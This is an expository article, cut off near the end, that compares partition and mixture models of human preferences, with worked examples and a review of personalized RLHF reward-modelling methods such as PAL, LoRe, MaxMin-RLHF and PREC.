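# Partition and mixture models of human preferences: one group per person, or a blend of group profiles

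## The two models and the terms they use

A preference model is a statistical description of what people choose, usually used to predict what they would choose next. Market researchers fit such models to purchases, political scientists to votes and survey answers, and AI developers to people's judgements about which of two machine-written responses is better. Anyone building a preference model has to decide how people may differ. A *partition model* sorts people into K groups and gives everyone in a group the same preference profile. A *mixture model* also has K profiles but lets each person be a blend of them, for instance 70% one and 30% another.

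Analysts usually have many people and only a few answers from each. If every person answered hundreds of questions, an analyst could fit a separate model to each person and would not have to choose between a partition and a mixture. As Chen, Chen and colleagues argue in *PAL* (2025), which presents a method for learning individual preferences over AI outputs, models with no shared structure need too much data per person and work poorly for new people.

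The opposite shortcut is to use one model for everybody and treat all disagreement as noise. Some of it is noise, because people misread, get tired and change their minds. But Chen and colleagues hold that disagreement also reflects real differences in what people like. One of their test sets contains judgements on summaries of Reddit posts, in a version where a majority prefers longer summaries and a minority prefers shorter ones, so no single preferred length describes both groups. The split is artificial, since summary length determines the answers.

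### From comparisons to rewards

The commonest raw material in AI work is the *pairwise comparison*: a person sees options A and B and picks one. A *reward function* r scores each option for a given person, with higher scores for the options she likes more. Nobody observes the scores. The analyst infers them from the choices, and for that she needs a rule connecting the two. The standard one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

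P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three gives 0.95, so choices are noisiest when the rewards are close. Adding ten points to every reward changes no prediction, because the probability depends only on the difference.

The formula is silent on where rewards come from. Clyde Coombs, writing in a psychology journal in 1950, proposed the *ideal point model*: options sit in a space, each person has a favourite position in it, and her liking falls as distance from that position grows. If the reward is minus the squared distance and the logistic function turns rewards into choices, this is a Bradley–Terry model with a particular kind of reward, as Chen and colleagues note. (Their own formulas use "reward" for the distance itself,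 so that lower is better. Here higher is always better.)

A small example will do for most of the argument. Put responses on an axis by length, with a short response at −1, a medium one at 0 and a long one at +1. One kind of person, Brief, has her ideal point at −1. Another, Thorough, has hers at +1. For Brief, the medium response is one step from the ideal and earns −1, while the long response is two steps away and earns −4. The lead is three points, so she picks medium with probability 0.95. Thorough gives medium −1 and long 0, so she picks medium with probability 0.27. The other pairs follow in the same way:

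| Choice | Brief | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
| short over medium | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| medium over long | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| short over long | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to a population that is half Brief and half Thorough scores short and long responses equally, because the population as a whole prefers each half the time. Equal scores imply that people are indifferent to length, although everyone in this population has a strong preference.

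### Types, weights and the simplex

Brief and Thorough are *preference types*, the shared patterns a model uses to describe individuals. Some papers call them prototypes, others extreme profiles. With K types, each person has a *weight vector* w = (w₁, …, w_K). Its entries are non-negative numbers that add up to one and measure how much of each type she has. The set of all weight vectors is the *simplex*. For two types it is a line segment, for three a filled triangle. Its corners, or *vertices*, are the pure types, with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else.

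In this notation the two models differ only in where w may lie:

- In a partition model, w is one of the K vertices.
- In a mixture model, w is any point of the simplex.

Every partition model is a special case of a mixture model with the same K types. The mixture model is more flexible, but the analyst must estimate K − 1 continuous numbers for each person instead of picking one of K labels.

The definition of the mixture model is also incomplete, because a weight vector of (0.7, 0.3) doesn't predict any choice until the analyst specifies how to use the weights. She can average the types' ideal points or their rewards. Or she can use a *switching model*, in which each answer comes from a single type, drawn at random with the person's weights as the probabilities. These options all give the same predictions at a vertex, where one type has all the weight, so the partition model doesn't require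 the analyst to pick one.

Neither model can correctly place a person who lies outside the *convex hull* of its types without another type. The convex hull is the set of all preference profiles that some weight vector can produce by averaging the types. If the averaging is over ideal points, the hull in the example runs from −1 to +1, which excludes a person with her ideal at +2, who wants responses longer than Thorough's ideal.

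Much published work divides along this line, even where the titles don't show it. In *Learning Mixed Membership Mallows Models from pairwise comparisons*, Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2015) tabulate seven models that learn rankings from a varied population, two of them from their own group. One column gives the prior on the weights, which is the distribution of weight vectors that the model assumes for the population. The entry is "vertices" for the four models by Farias and colleagues, Lu and Boutilier, Awasthi and colleagues, and Oh and Shah, meaning that all the probability is on the corners of the simplex. Gormley and Murphy's model has a Dirichlet prior, a standard family of distributions that spreads people over the interior. The two models from Ding's group allow a general prior. Ding and colleagues also prove that when their own model's prior has probability only on the vertices, it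 reduces to the older model in which each user has one ranking type.

*Statistical Models for Partial Membership* (Heller, Williamson and Ghahramani, 2008) starts with a partition model, in which an item's membership in each cluster is either 0 or 1, and then lets memberships take any value in between. One parameter controls how much items mix clusters. As it shrinks to zero, each item comes to belong entirely to one cluster, as in the partition model. As it grows without limit, all items converge on the same blend of clusters, which amounts to using a single model for everybody.

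### Latent classes and grades of membership

Both ideas are much older than AI feedback. The statistical form of the partition model is the *latent class model*, in which the analyst infers unobserved types from people's answers. Gross and Manrique-Vallier (2012), in *A Mixed-Membership Approach to the Assessment of Political Ideology from Survey Responses*, cite Goodman's 1974 work for this model and object that it does not allow for people who lie between the categories of a typology. The alternative is the *grade-of-membership model*, which Tolley and Manton credit to Woodbury and Clive in 1974 and to Woodbury and co-authors in 1978; the 1978 paper used it to define diseases. It is a switching model, and statisticians classify it as a "mixed membership" model. Gu, Erosheva and colleagues (2023), in *Dimension-Grouped Mixed Membership Models for Multivariate Categorical Data*, list text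 mining and population genetics among the fields that have since adopted such models. In work on AI feedback, Chen and colleagues simulate a "mixture setting", where each artificial user lies in the convex hull of the types, and a "partition setting", where each user is a copy of one type picked at random.

The statistical term *finite mixture* can be misleading. It means that the population is a mixture of types, while each person has exactly one type. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter, 2018) uses the standard notation, in which every observation has a single unobserved label and the "component weights" give the probability of each label. Without further information about a person, those weights are the types' shares of the population. A finite mixture of preference types is therefore a latent class model and belongs with the partition models, as do the "mixture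 of Mallows" models in the "vertices" rows of Ding's table. From here on, "mixture model" means only a model in which one person can be a blend.

### What "60% Brief" can mean

The confusion of names matters because it comes with a confusion of numbers. Ruth, a third person in the length example, has compared a short response with a long one twice, picking short the first time and long the second. She then picked a medium response over a long one. Suppose 30% of the population is Brief and 70% is Thorough.

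A latent class model handles her as follows. The two short-against-long answers cancel, because each type makes one of them very likely (0.98) and the other very unlikely (0.02). That leaves the third answer, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that Ruth is Brief:

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.27) ≈ 0.60

This is a *membership probability*. Ruth is either wholly Brief or wholly Thorough, and after three answers the analyst gives Brief a 60% probability and Thorough 40%. *Growth Mixture Modeling with Measurement Selection* (2017) treats such probabilities as a measure of uncertainty in the assignment. If Ruth picks medium over long again in the fourth comparison, the probability of Brief rises to 84%, and another such choice raises it to 95%. If she picks long in the fourth comparison instead, it falls to 9%.

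A mixture model might also assign Ruth the number 0.6, but as a weight, describing her as 60% Brief and 40% Thorough. The analyst may be quite sure of this weight. More answers make the estimate more precise but don't tend to push it to 0 or 1. Statisticians often illustrate the difference with ancestry. Erosheva and Fienberg (2011), in *Mixed Membership Models*, contrast a person of one-quarter European and three-quarters Asian ancestry with a person who has a 25% chance of being European and a 75% chance of being Asian. Heller and colleagues add that a DNA test could resolve uncertainty about someone's background but could not change a mixed background.

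The population share (the 30% in the calculation) is a different quantity again, and you can't tell from it how individuals are made up. A population that averages 30% Brief may consist of three pure Briefs for every seven pure Thoroughs, or of people who are each 30% Brief. Heller and colleagues raise the same question about ethnic composition, and their spread parameter distinguishes the cases.

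A membership probability close to one shows only that the type fits the person better than the other types in the model, not that it fits well. Suppose someone compares medium with long ten times and chooses medium six times. A Thorough person would choose medium at least six times in only about 3% of such runs. Yet starting from the same 30/70 split, the latent class model gives a probability above 98% that she is Thorough, because Brief fits her choices even worse.

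The two models overlap somewhat, because any mixed membership model can be rewritten as a finite mixture with far more components. *Exponential Family Mixed Membership Models for Soft Clustering of Multivariate Data* (2016) notes this, citing earlier proofs. In a switching model with two types and ten questions, each assignment of types to the questions becomes a class, such as "Brief on the first three questions, Thorough on the rest". That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classes, and each person belongs to exactly one. The claim that everyone has one type is therefore informative only if K is small, which an analyst with few answers per person needs in any case.

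A model with only these two types and no blending has to treat one of Ruth's first two answers as a one-in-fifty accident. It may have been an accident, but she may also be a blend of the two types, want short responses to some questions and long responses to others, or like medium-length responses best. Her three answers are too few to tell which is true.

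## The case for giving each person one type

With only three answers from Ruth, a defender of the partition model would ask whether she is closer to Brief or Thorough, which a handful of answers can usually settle, rather than try to find her exact position between them. The defender claims that treating similar people as identical gains more than it loses, which doesn't require believing that people really come in K varieties. For example, *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) models everyone in a cluster as having the same preference vector, but acknowledges in a footnote that real members would be similar rather than identical.

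### What five answers can settle

Suppose the analyst already knows two types and has questions on which they disagree. On each question, a person gives the answer typical of her own type with probability 0.8 and the answer typical of the other type with probability 0.2. The analyst asks five questions and goes with the majority. She picks the wrong type if the person gives two or fewer answers typical of her own:

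P(wrong) = 0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ + 10 × 0.8² × 0.2³ ≈ 0.0003 + 0.0064 + 0.0512 ≈ 0.058

That is about 6%. With nine answers the figure is 2%, and with fifteen it is 0.4%.

Now suppose the person is a blend who switches between the types, with weight w on the first. Each answer is typical of the first type with probability q = 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.6w. The analyst observes the share of such answers, subtracts 0.2 and divides by 0.6 to get an estimate of w. The division magnifies the sampling error. For someone split evenly between the types, q is 0.5 and the standard error after n answers is

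SE(w) = √(0.25 / n) / 0.6

A standard error of 0.1 requires n = 0.25 / 0.06² ≈ 69, or about 70 answers. Even then, a 95% interval for an evenly split person runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. After five answers, the standard error is 0.37 and the interval covers every possible weight. Halving the standard error from 0.1 to 0.05 takes about 280 answers.

The comparison somewhat favors the partition model, because the 6% error rate applies only to people who do belong to one type. An evenly blended person answers these questions at random, so 37.5% of the time they will give at least four of their five answers on the same side. A latent class model that starts from equal shares will then report a membership probability above 98%. The 6% also depends on the types being far apart. If one type gives a certain answer with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, the majority of five answers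 is wrong 32% of the time, and the analyst needs about 60 answers to get back to 6%. The blend weight also becomes harder to estimate, with 625 answers needed for a standard error of 0.1. Chen and colleagues dispute how much data blending needs, and give bounds on the number of answers their own mixture model requires.

### Two ways to find the types

So far the analyst has known the types in advance, but usually she has to learn them from the same answers. To fit Brief's reward model she needs to know who is Brief, which she can't tell without the model. Both standard algorithms start by guessing either the reward models or who belongs to each type, then improve the two in turn.

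*Hard clustering* goes as follows:

1. Start with K reward models, either random or pretrained.
2. For each person, work out how probable each model makes her whole set of answers, and assign her to the model that makes them most probable.
3. Refit each model on its members' answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody moves.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, write the goal as a single formula. Choose K reward models to maximise

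Σᵢ maxₖ Σⱼ log Pₖ(answer j of person i)

The maximum over k makes this a partition model, since each person's contribution to the total comes only from the model that fits her best. If step 3 finds the best fit each time, neither step can lower the total. There are finitely many ways to divide people into K groups, so the procedure eventually stops.

*Expectation-maximisation* (EM) goes back to a 1977 paper by Dempster, Laird and Rubin. It replaces the assignment in step 2 with a membership probability for each person and type, calculated by Bayes' rule as for Ruth. In step 3 it refits every model on everyone's answers, weighted by those probabilities, and updates the types' shares of the population. EM would count each of Ruth's three answers as 0.6 of an answer when refitting Brief's model and 0.4 when refitting Thorough's, whereas hard clustering would count all three in full for Brief.

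In a small example, hard clustering settles faster than EM. Five people each compare a short response with a long one five times, and they pick the short one 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0 times. Each type's reward model is a single number, its probability of picking the short response. The two types start at 0.6 and 0.4. Hard clustering puts the first three people in one group and the last two in the other, and refitting gives 12/15 = 0.80 and 1/10 = 0.10, after which nobody changes group. EM, starting from the same values with equal shares for the two types, reaches only 0.73 and 0.29 after one round, because people whose type is uncertain still count toward both estimates. EM eventually converges close to the hard-clustering result, at about 0.80 and 0.11, and gives the person who picked the short response three times a 97% probability of belonging to the first type.

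### A list of policies short enough to check

A second argument is that sorting people into K types limits how many policies a developer must validate. A *policy* is the rule by which a robot or a language model decides what to do, and developers train one for each reward function they want to serve. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the powered exoskeleton, a wearable frame that moves the legs. The US Food and Drug Administration treats medical exoskeletons as Class II devices, and its requirements include software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A maker that trains a separate policy for each wearer has more software to validate for each new wearer, whereas one that trains K policies has only K to validate. The maker chooses K, and can choose a smaller one where regulators are stricter. *Toward Deployable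 Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics*, an abstract of the same work, adds that individual policies are costly to scale.

Using a mixture model fully would bring the problem back. People with weights of 0.7/0.3 and 0.6/0.4 have different reward functions, so each would get a different policy. Testing the K pure policies wouldn't show how the policies for blends behave.

Kim's group call their method PREC, for Preference-based Reward Clustering. People watch short clips of a simulated robot moving and label each one good or bad. The researchers first train an encoder, a network that turns the robot's state and action into a compact description, on everyone's clips. The encoder learns by predicting how the robot's state will change in the next step, without using the labels, so errors in them can't affect it. The researchers then freeze the encoder and fit K small reward models on top. They calculate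 membership probabilities, assign each user to her most probable group, and refit. They modify hard clustering by adding a "leak", which means each user also counts towards the groups she is not in, with a weight of 0.05. After eight rounds they train one policy per group.

The users in the experiments were 30 scripts. Each had a weight vector over three features of movement, such as posture, keeping direction and keeping to a target speed, and labelled a clip good if its weighted score was above 0.5. The clustering test used 50 labels per user in each of four simulated environments. The researchers used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how compact the groups were in terms of the users' true weights. PREC scored 0.64 with two groups, 0.61 with three and 0.54 with five. The best rivals scored 0.62, 0.53 and 0.27, even though they had access to the true features and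 PREC did not. The rivals made separate estimates for each user and then grouped the estimates. Kim and colleagues think they fell behind because 50 labels are too few for good individual estimates, whereas PREC pools labels as it goes.

The second test measured how well the resulting policies suited the users, with 50 labels per user in two environments and 100 in the other two. The alternatives included one policy for everybody, a separate policy for each user, and methods that learn a personal vector for each user within a shared model. The measures were average satisfaction, average satisfaction among the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which penalises inequality. With clean labels, PREC with three or five groups scored higher than all the alternatives on all three measures in every environment. This pattern largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

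This is good evidence for pooling when labels are scarce, but weaker evidence for the partition model. The scripted users are themselves blends, spread over a simplex with the three features at its corners. None of the competing methods modelled them as blends of a few shared types, so the experiment never compared a partition with a mixture. It also shows that a deployer can limit the number of policies without believing that people come in types. The deployer could fit a mixture model, then give each person whichever of K validated policies best suits that person's weights. The need to validate policies limits what a company can ship, but has little bearing on how an analyst should describe the customers.

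There is less evidence from real people. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) used human judgements on summaries of Reddit posts. It learned a vector for each of 21 workers, divided the workers into two groups by similarity and trained a reward model for each group. The group models picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for one model trained on everybody and 50% for guessing. The paper describes the work as preliminary and reports neither error bars nor the shared model's accuracy on each group separately. One group's comparisons may have been easier. The gain is too small to be strong evidence for separate groups, and the low accuracy suggests that fitted types may predict individual answers with accuracy far below 0.8.

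### Protecting the worst-off group

The fairness argument for groups comes from work on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well on a reward model fitted to people's choices. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) consider a single reward model fitted to a population made up of groups, which learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by group size. They prove that the resulting error for a group is at least proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how much its preferences differ from everyone else's. This lower bound on error is therefore highest for small groups with unusual preferences.

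They also measured the effect, with GPT-4 playing the annotators in two groups that had different preferences. They trained one reward model on the combined data and varied the ratio of the groups:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Once the minority is outnumbered two to one, the shared model predicts its choices slightly worse than a coin would.

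Their remedy is to fit one reward model per group, then train a single policy to maximise the expected reward of whichever group is currently doing worst, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. They call the group-finding step EM, but it is hard clustering in the sense used here, and *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) classifies it that way. In a test with 60 simulated users from two groups, the algorithm had assigned everyone to the right group after four rounds. For one pair of groups, the final policy beat the untrained starting model in 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60.0% by the minority's. A policy trained on a single reward model from 10:1 data won 55.1% and 45.1%. GPT-4 judged the comparisons on only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the minority's 15-point gain is harder to dismiss.

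In their earlier, smaller experiment, 80% of simulated users wanted film reviews with a positive tone and 20% wanted short ones. One review can be both, so the policy could satisfy everyone. The Brief and Thorough types, however, want opposite things. Suppose 10% of people are Brief and 90% are Thorough, and the policy must give everyone the same length. Long responses have an average reward of −0.4 and medium ones −1, so a policy that maximises the average writes long responses, which give Brief people −4. Under the max-min rule, the policy writes medium responses, which give both types −1. Compared with long responses, each Thorough person loses one point and each Brief person gains three. Whether that is fair is an ethical question that the statistics can't settle.

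Without groups, the analyst could try to offer a guarantee of this kind to the worst-off individual, and Park and colleagues include a rule for combining rewards that does this in the limit. But when each person gives few answers, the individual who seems worst off may just be the one with the noisiest estimate. Defenders of giving each person one type argue that pooling her answers with those of similar people reduces this noise.

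That is an argument for types, though, and a mixture model has types too. If a blended person's reward is the weighted average of the types' rewards, it can't fall below the lowest of them, so a policy that guarantees some minimum for every pure type also guarantees it for every blend. A partition model gives no such guarantee to someone whose group describes her badly. Grouping also doesn't always help the worst-off in practice. Kim and colleagues varied the number of labels in one of their four environments, and when labels were few, the single pooled policy was best or nearly best for the worst-off 30%.

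### When the grouping is wrong

All of this assumes that the analyst has found reasonable groups, which requires first choosing how many to use. If she chooses too few, people of different types share a model. Shen and colleagues prove that if subgroups differ, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that neither more data nor a more flexible reward function can remove. The same applies to the model for any group that contains two types. If she chooses too many, each model is trained on data from fewer people. Kim and colleagues leave the number of groups to the deployer, and Chakraborty and colleagues built their two groups themselves, so neither team had to infer the number from the data.

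Park and colleagues put the trade-off into a theorem. They assume that all the reward functions draw on k shared features, with each person weighting the features in her own way, so the clusters are an approximation from the start. Let n be the number of answers per person. Leaving out some terms, the average loss per person from using her cluster's policy instead of the best one for her is at most a constant times

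[ kK log(n/k) / n + d² ]^(1/4)

Here d is the average discrepancy between a person's answers and the pooled answers of her cluster, measured by how much the same reward function's fit can differ between the two. Adding clusters raises the first term and lowers the second.

The theorem gives clustering mixed support. Park's group also prove a bound for learning a separate weighting of the shared features for each person, and that bound shrinks faster. Ignoring logarithms, sixteen times as many answers per person would cut the individual bound to a quarter but the clustering bound only to a half, even if everyone in a cluster were identical. The group attribute this mainly to their proof, which has to cover every possible assignment of people to clusters. A slower-shrinking upper bound doesn't show that clustering performs worse. But the first term of the clustering bound shrinks with the number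 of answers per person and not with the number of people, so the theorem doesn't capture the benefit of pooling either.

The d² term doesn't shrink as answers accumulate. If the people in a group differ, more data gives a better estimate of the group's average, which is still wrong for most of them. The effect appears in Kim's experiment, which varied the number of labels per user. Between 10 and 50 labels, PREC was well ahead of both individual policies and a single pooled one. At 500, individual policies had the highest average satisfaction and the highest geometric mean. Kim and colleagues reply that a company may still be unable to maintain and validate a policy for every customer. At that point, the case for grouping depends on the difficulty of validation, since a shortage of data no longer justifies it.

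The last danger is that hard clustering can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose the types for the five people who picked the short response 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0 times start at 0.95 and 0.70 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. Hard clustering then assigns only the first person to the first type. Refitting gives that type a probability of 5/5 = 1.00 and the other 8/20 = 0.40. A probability of 1.00 makes even one long choice impossible, so nobody else can ever join the first type. The procedure stops with someone who picked short four times out of five in the same group as someone who never did. The earlier division into three and two makes the data about fifteen times as probable, but the algorithm cannot reach it from here.

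The leak in PREC addresses this problem. If the other four people count towards the first type with weight 0.05, refitting gives 5.4/6 = 0.90 instead of 1.00. The person with four short picks now fits the first type better and moves to it, and the person with three does the same a round later. The leak also introduces a small bias by pulling the types towards each other, so they end at 0.78 and 0.15 instead of 0.80 and 0.10. When Kim and colleagues removed the leak from PREC, satisfaction among the worst-off 30% fell from 0.48 to 0.36 in one environment and by much less in the other three.

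EM also recovers from the bad start in this example, because it never rules anyone out completely, but it can get stuck elsewhere. Shen and colleagues, who fit a related model, add a penalty that stops one component from taking over. Analysts also often run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the best fit. Kim and colleagues prove that their procedure never lowers its objective from one round to the next, but the hard clustering that got stuck has the same guarantee.

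## The case for describing each person as a blend of types

Some people like medium-length responses best. Someone whose ideal point is 0 picks medium over short with probability 0.73, and medium over long with the same probability. If a partition has only the groups Brief and Thorough, neither fits her. Assigning her to Brief gives a predicted probability of only 0.27 that she picks medium over short, and assigning her to Thorough gives the same low probability that she picks medium over long. Collecting more answers from her doesn't correct either prediction.

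An analyst could add a new type for a person who falls between two existing ones, but the number of types grows quickly if people can lie anywhere between the extremes. If everyone is a blend of three extreme types, giving each blend its own type in steps of 10% takes 66 types. With five extremes it takes 1,001, and most of those would have few members to learn from. A mixture model needs only the three or five extreme types and a vector of weights for each person, so everyone's answers help estimate the same few patterns.

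The main objection to blends was that estimating a person's weights takes too many answers, about 70 for a standard error of 0.1. That figure came from a switching model with rather noisy types. If a person's rewards are the weighted average of the types' rewards, about 52 answers are enough for the same types. Clearer types reduce the number much more. Brief people pick short over long 98% of the time and Thorough people 2%. For an evenly blended person, the usual large-sample formula then gives a standard error of 0.1 after six or seven answers to that question. Someone who is 90% Brief needs about 40, because she nearly always picks short and each answer adds little information about her weights.

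### How PAL learns types and weights

PAL, the method of Chen and colleagues, starts from a language model's *embedding* of a prompt and a response, a list of numbers representing the text. Distances between embeddings may not match what people find similar, so PAL learns a map f, shared by everyone, into a new space where distances do match. In the version that needs the least compute, f is a two-layer neural network on top of a frozen language model.

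The method comes in two forms. In PAL-A, the types are K ideal points p₁, …, p_K. A person with weight vector w has the ideal point

a = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K

Her reward for response x to prompt c is −‖f(x, c) − f(a)‖², the negative squared distance between the response and her ideal point after f maps both. The averaging comes before the mapping, so unless f is linear, her mapped ideal point need not lie between the mapped types.

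Each person in PAL-A has one ideal point for all prompts. PAL-B replaces the K ideal points with K functions g₁, …, g_K of the prompt, each returning a direction in the learned space. A person's own direction is the weighted average of these, and her reward is the inner product

r(x, c) = f(x) · (w₁g₁(c) + … + w_K g_K(c))

which is high when the response points the way she wants for that prompt. A single type can now prefer short answers to factual questions and long answers to coding questions. The weights themselves don't vary with the prompt, so nobody can be mostly one type for recipes and mostly another for code. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default, because PAL-A can take more engineering to train well.

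Training starts from a random map, random types and random weights, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of comparisons from the pooled data, mixing people.
2. For each comparison, compute the person's ideal point (or direction) from the types and her current weights.
3. Score both responses, and compute a loss that is larger the more the scores favour the response she rejected.
4. Adjust the map, the types and the weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss.

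Training adjusts a person's weights using only her own answers, but it adjusts the map and the types using everyone's. PAL keeps each weight vector on the simplex with the *softmax* function, which turns any K numbers into positive weights that add up to one. In the experiments on Reddit summaries, the weights had a learning rate 50 times that of the small network, to encourage them to shift between types early in training. Softmax weights can become tiny but never reach zero, so PAL doesn't permanently exclude anyone from a type, as hard clustering did to the person who picked short four times out of five. Training can still end in a poor solution, because PAL learns the types and the weights together.

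Adding a new user takes much less work. The analyst keeps the map and the types fixed and fits only the user's K weights to her few answers. Before she answers anything, the analyst can give her the average weights of the existing users.

### Why the weights are easy to fit

If the map is linear, each comparison gives simple information about the weights. Let f(x) = Ax for some matrix A, treat the prompt as part of x, and write M = AᵀA. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

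r(x) = −xᵀMx + 2xᵀMa − aᵀMa

The last term is the only one with a squared ideal point, and it is the same for every response. It therefore cancels when we compare x with another response y. Putting the K ideal points into the columns of a matrix P, so that a = Pw, leaves

r(x) − r(y) = yᵀMy − xᵀMx + 2(x − y)ᵀMPw

The weights appear only in the last term, which is linear in them. With logistic loss and known types, finding the best w is therefore a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one. The same is true of PAL-B once its functions are fixed, because its rewards are also linear in the weights.

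In the length example, let b be the weight on Brief. The ideal point is then 1 − 2b, medium leads long by 4b − 1 points, and short leads long by 8b − 4. Ruth picked short over long once, long over short once, and medium over long once. These answers are most probable when b ≈ 0.53, which puts her ideal point just on the short side of medium. They are about 11 times as probable under this blend as under Brief, the better-fitting of the two pure types. Part of that advantage comes from choosing the weight after seeing the answers. Averaged over all possible weights, her answers are still about ten times as probable as under the latent class model with its 30/70 split.

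The estimate is still imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.17. Nearly all the advantage comes from Ruth's reversal on short versus long, which may have been an accident.

### How many answers a blend needs

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about linear PAL-A. Both concern the *excess risk*, which is how much worse the fitted model does on new comparisons than the best model of the same form. Let D be the length of the embedding, N the number of users and m the number of answers from each. For people in the training data, leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess risk is at most

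√[(D² + KD + KN) / (Nm)]

The numerator matches the number of values the model must learn: D² entries in the matrix M, D coordinates for each of K types, and K weights for each of N people. The denominator is the total number of answers. Once N is at least D², the bound simplifies to √(K/m), so the number of answers each person must give grows with K. Without shared types, each person has a separate ideal point with D coordinates. Chen and colleagues adapt a 2022 result by Canal and co-authors for this case. DN replaces KD + KN in the numerator, and the number of answers needed per person grows with D. Embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while K may be two or five.

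However, the condition on N is hard to meet. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which presents a related method, uses embeddings with D = 4,096, so D² is about 17 million. PRISM, one of its datasets, has only 1,500 participants. Taken at face value with K = 5, the expressions imply that the answers needed per person are proportional to about 11,200 with shared types and 15,300 without. Sharing types saves only about a quarter because most of both totals comes from learning the D × D map. In a smaller problem such as Chen's simulations, with 16 dimensions, three types and 100 users, the figures are about 6 and 19. These are upper bounds without their constants, so they show how the need for data scales, not how many answers to collect.

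For a new user who gives m answers, the bound has two terms:

√[(D² + DK²) / N] + √(K/m)

The left-hand term is the error from learning the map and the types from other people. It falls as the number of those people grows, but more answers from each of them don't reduce it. The right-hand term is the error from fitting the newcomer's K weights, and it halves when the newcomer gives four times as many answers. In the simulations, 40 answers were enough to predict new users about as well as known ones.

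Both theorems assume a linear map, although PAL's tests on real data use neural networks. They also assume that the two items in each comparison are independent random draws from a sphere, whereas a real comparison usually involves two responses to the same prompt. New users must come from the same population as the old ones. K is also fixed in advance. If it is too small, the theorems still hold, but even the best model with that K may be poor, and the excess risk doesn't include this shortfall.

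The theorems compare blends with fully individual models, not with partitions. The technique behind their proofs can't show that a partition predicts a new person's choices better than a blend, even though choosing one of K labels looks easier than fitting K weights and five answers were more useful for labels. The technique measures how closely the scores from a family of models can match random answers. When scores are linear in the weights, no blend of K given types can match random answers better than the best of those types does alone. Partitions and blends therefore get the same bound, which grows only with the logarithm of K. Estimating weights accurately takes more answers than identifying a label accurately, but good predictions may not require accurate weights.

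Chen's simulations also include people who come in distinct types. The researchers placed 100 artificial users at three points in a plane and fitted PAL to their comparisons. With K = 3, PAL recovered the three types and placed the users close to them, although it was free to place them anywhere in between. With K = 2, one learned type landed near a true one and the other between the remaining two. This supports starting with a mixture model, since an analyst who is unsure whether people are blends can check the fitted weights. The test was easy, though, because the artificial users always chose the closer item, without noise. A person with five noisy answers could easily be placed between types by chance.

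### Shared rewards and uncertain weights

LoRe does without ideal points. It learns K reward functions R₁, …, R_K and gives each person the reward

r(x) = w₁R₁(x) + … + w_K R_K(x)

with w again on the simplex. In the version that Bose and colleagues test, each R_k is a direction in the embedding space, and a response's score is how far it lies along that direction. With K = 5 this leaves about 20,000 shared numbers to learn, compared with nearly 17 million in a 4,096 × 4,096 map. PAL-B is a special case of LoRe, as Bose and colleagues point out, in which R_k(x) is the inner product of f(x) and g_k(c).

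LoRe fits the reward functions and everyone's weights together, using logistic loss. It averages the loss within each person before summing these averages across people, so someone with a thousand answers counts no more than someone with ten. For a new user, it freezes the reward functions and fits only that user's weights.

Bose and colleagues argue that their approach avoids rigid categories. They write that sorting people by demographics or personality overlooks differences within each group and fails people who don't fit the categories. Any partition with few groups overlooks differences within them. Poor fit is less of a problem for a latent class model, which derives its types from people's answers and needn't follow demographic lines.

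A fitted weight vector doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. PAL and LoRe both return a single best estimate, whether a person has given 3 answers or 300. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) try to fix this by representing each person as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over a space of preferences.

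Variational Reward Factorization (VRF) turns each of a person's comparisons into a Gaussian, with a centre for what the comparison suggests about the person and a spread for how vague it is. It multiplies these Gaussians together, which gives clearer comparisons more influence. If one comparison places the person at 0 with variance 1 and another places them at 1 with variance 4, the result is centred at 0.2 with variance 0.8. The K types are Gaussians in the same space. VRF measures the person's distance to each type, counting differences in both centre and spread, and passes the distances through a softmax so that nearer types get more weight. In one illustration from PRISM, two people have equally consistent preferences, but the one who gave 3 comparisons has a much wider distribution than the one who gave 19.

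A person's own spread affects her weights only if the types differ in spread. If all the types had the same spread, hers would add the same amount to every distance and drop out of the softmax, so her weights would be the same however uncertain she was.

VRF also reduces the model's confidence when the types disagree about a comparison. Let Δ_k be type k's lead for one response over the other, μ the weighted average of these leads, and s² their weighted variance. The probability that the person picks the first response is approximately the logistic function of

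μ / √(1 + πs²/8)

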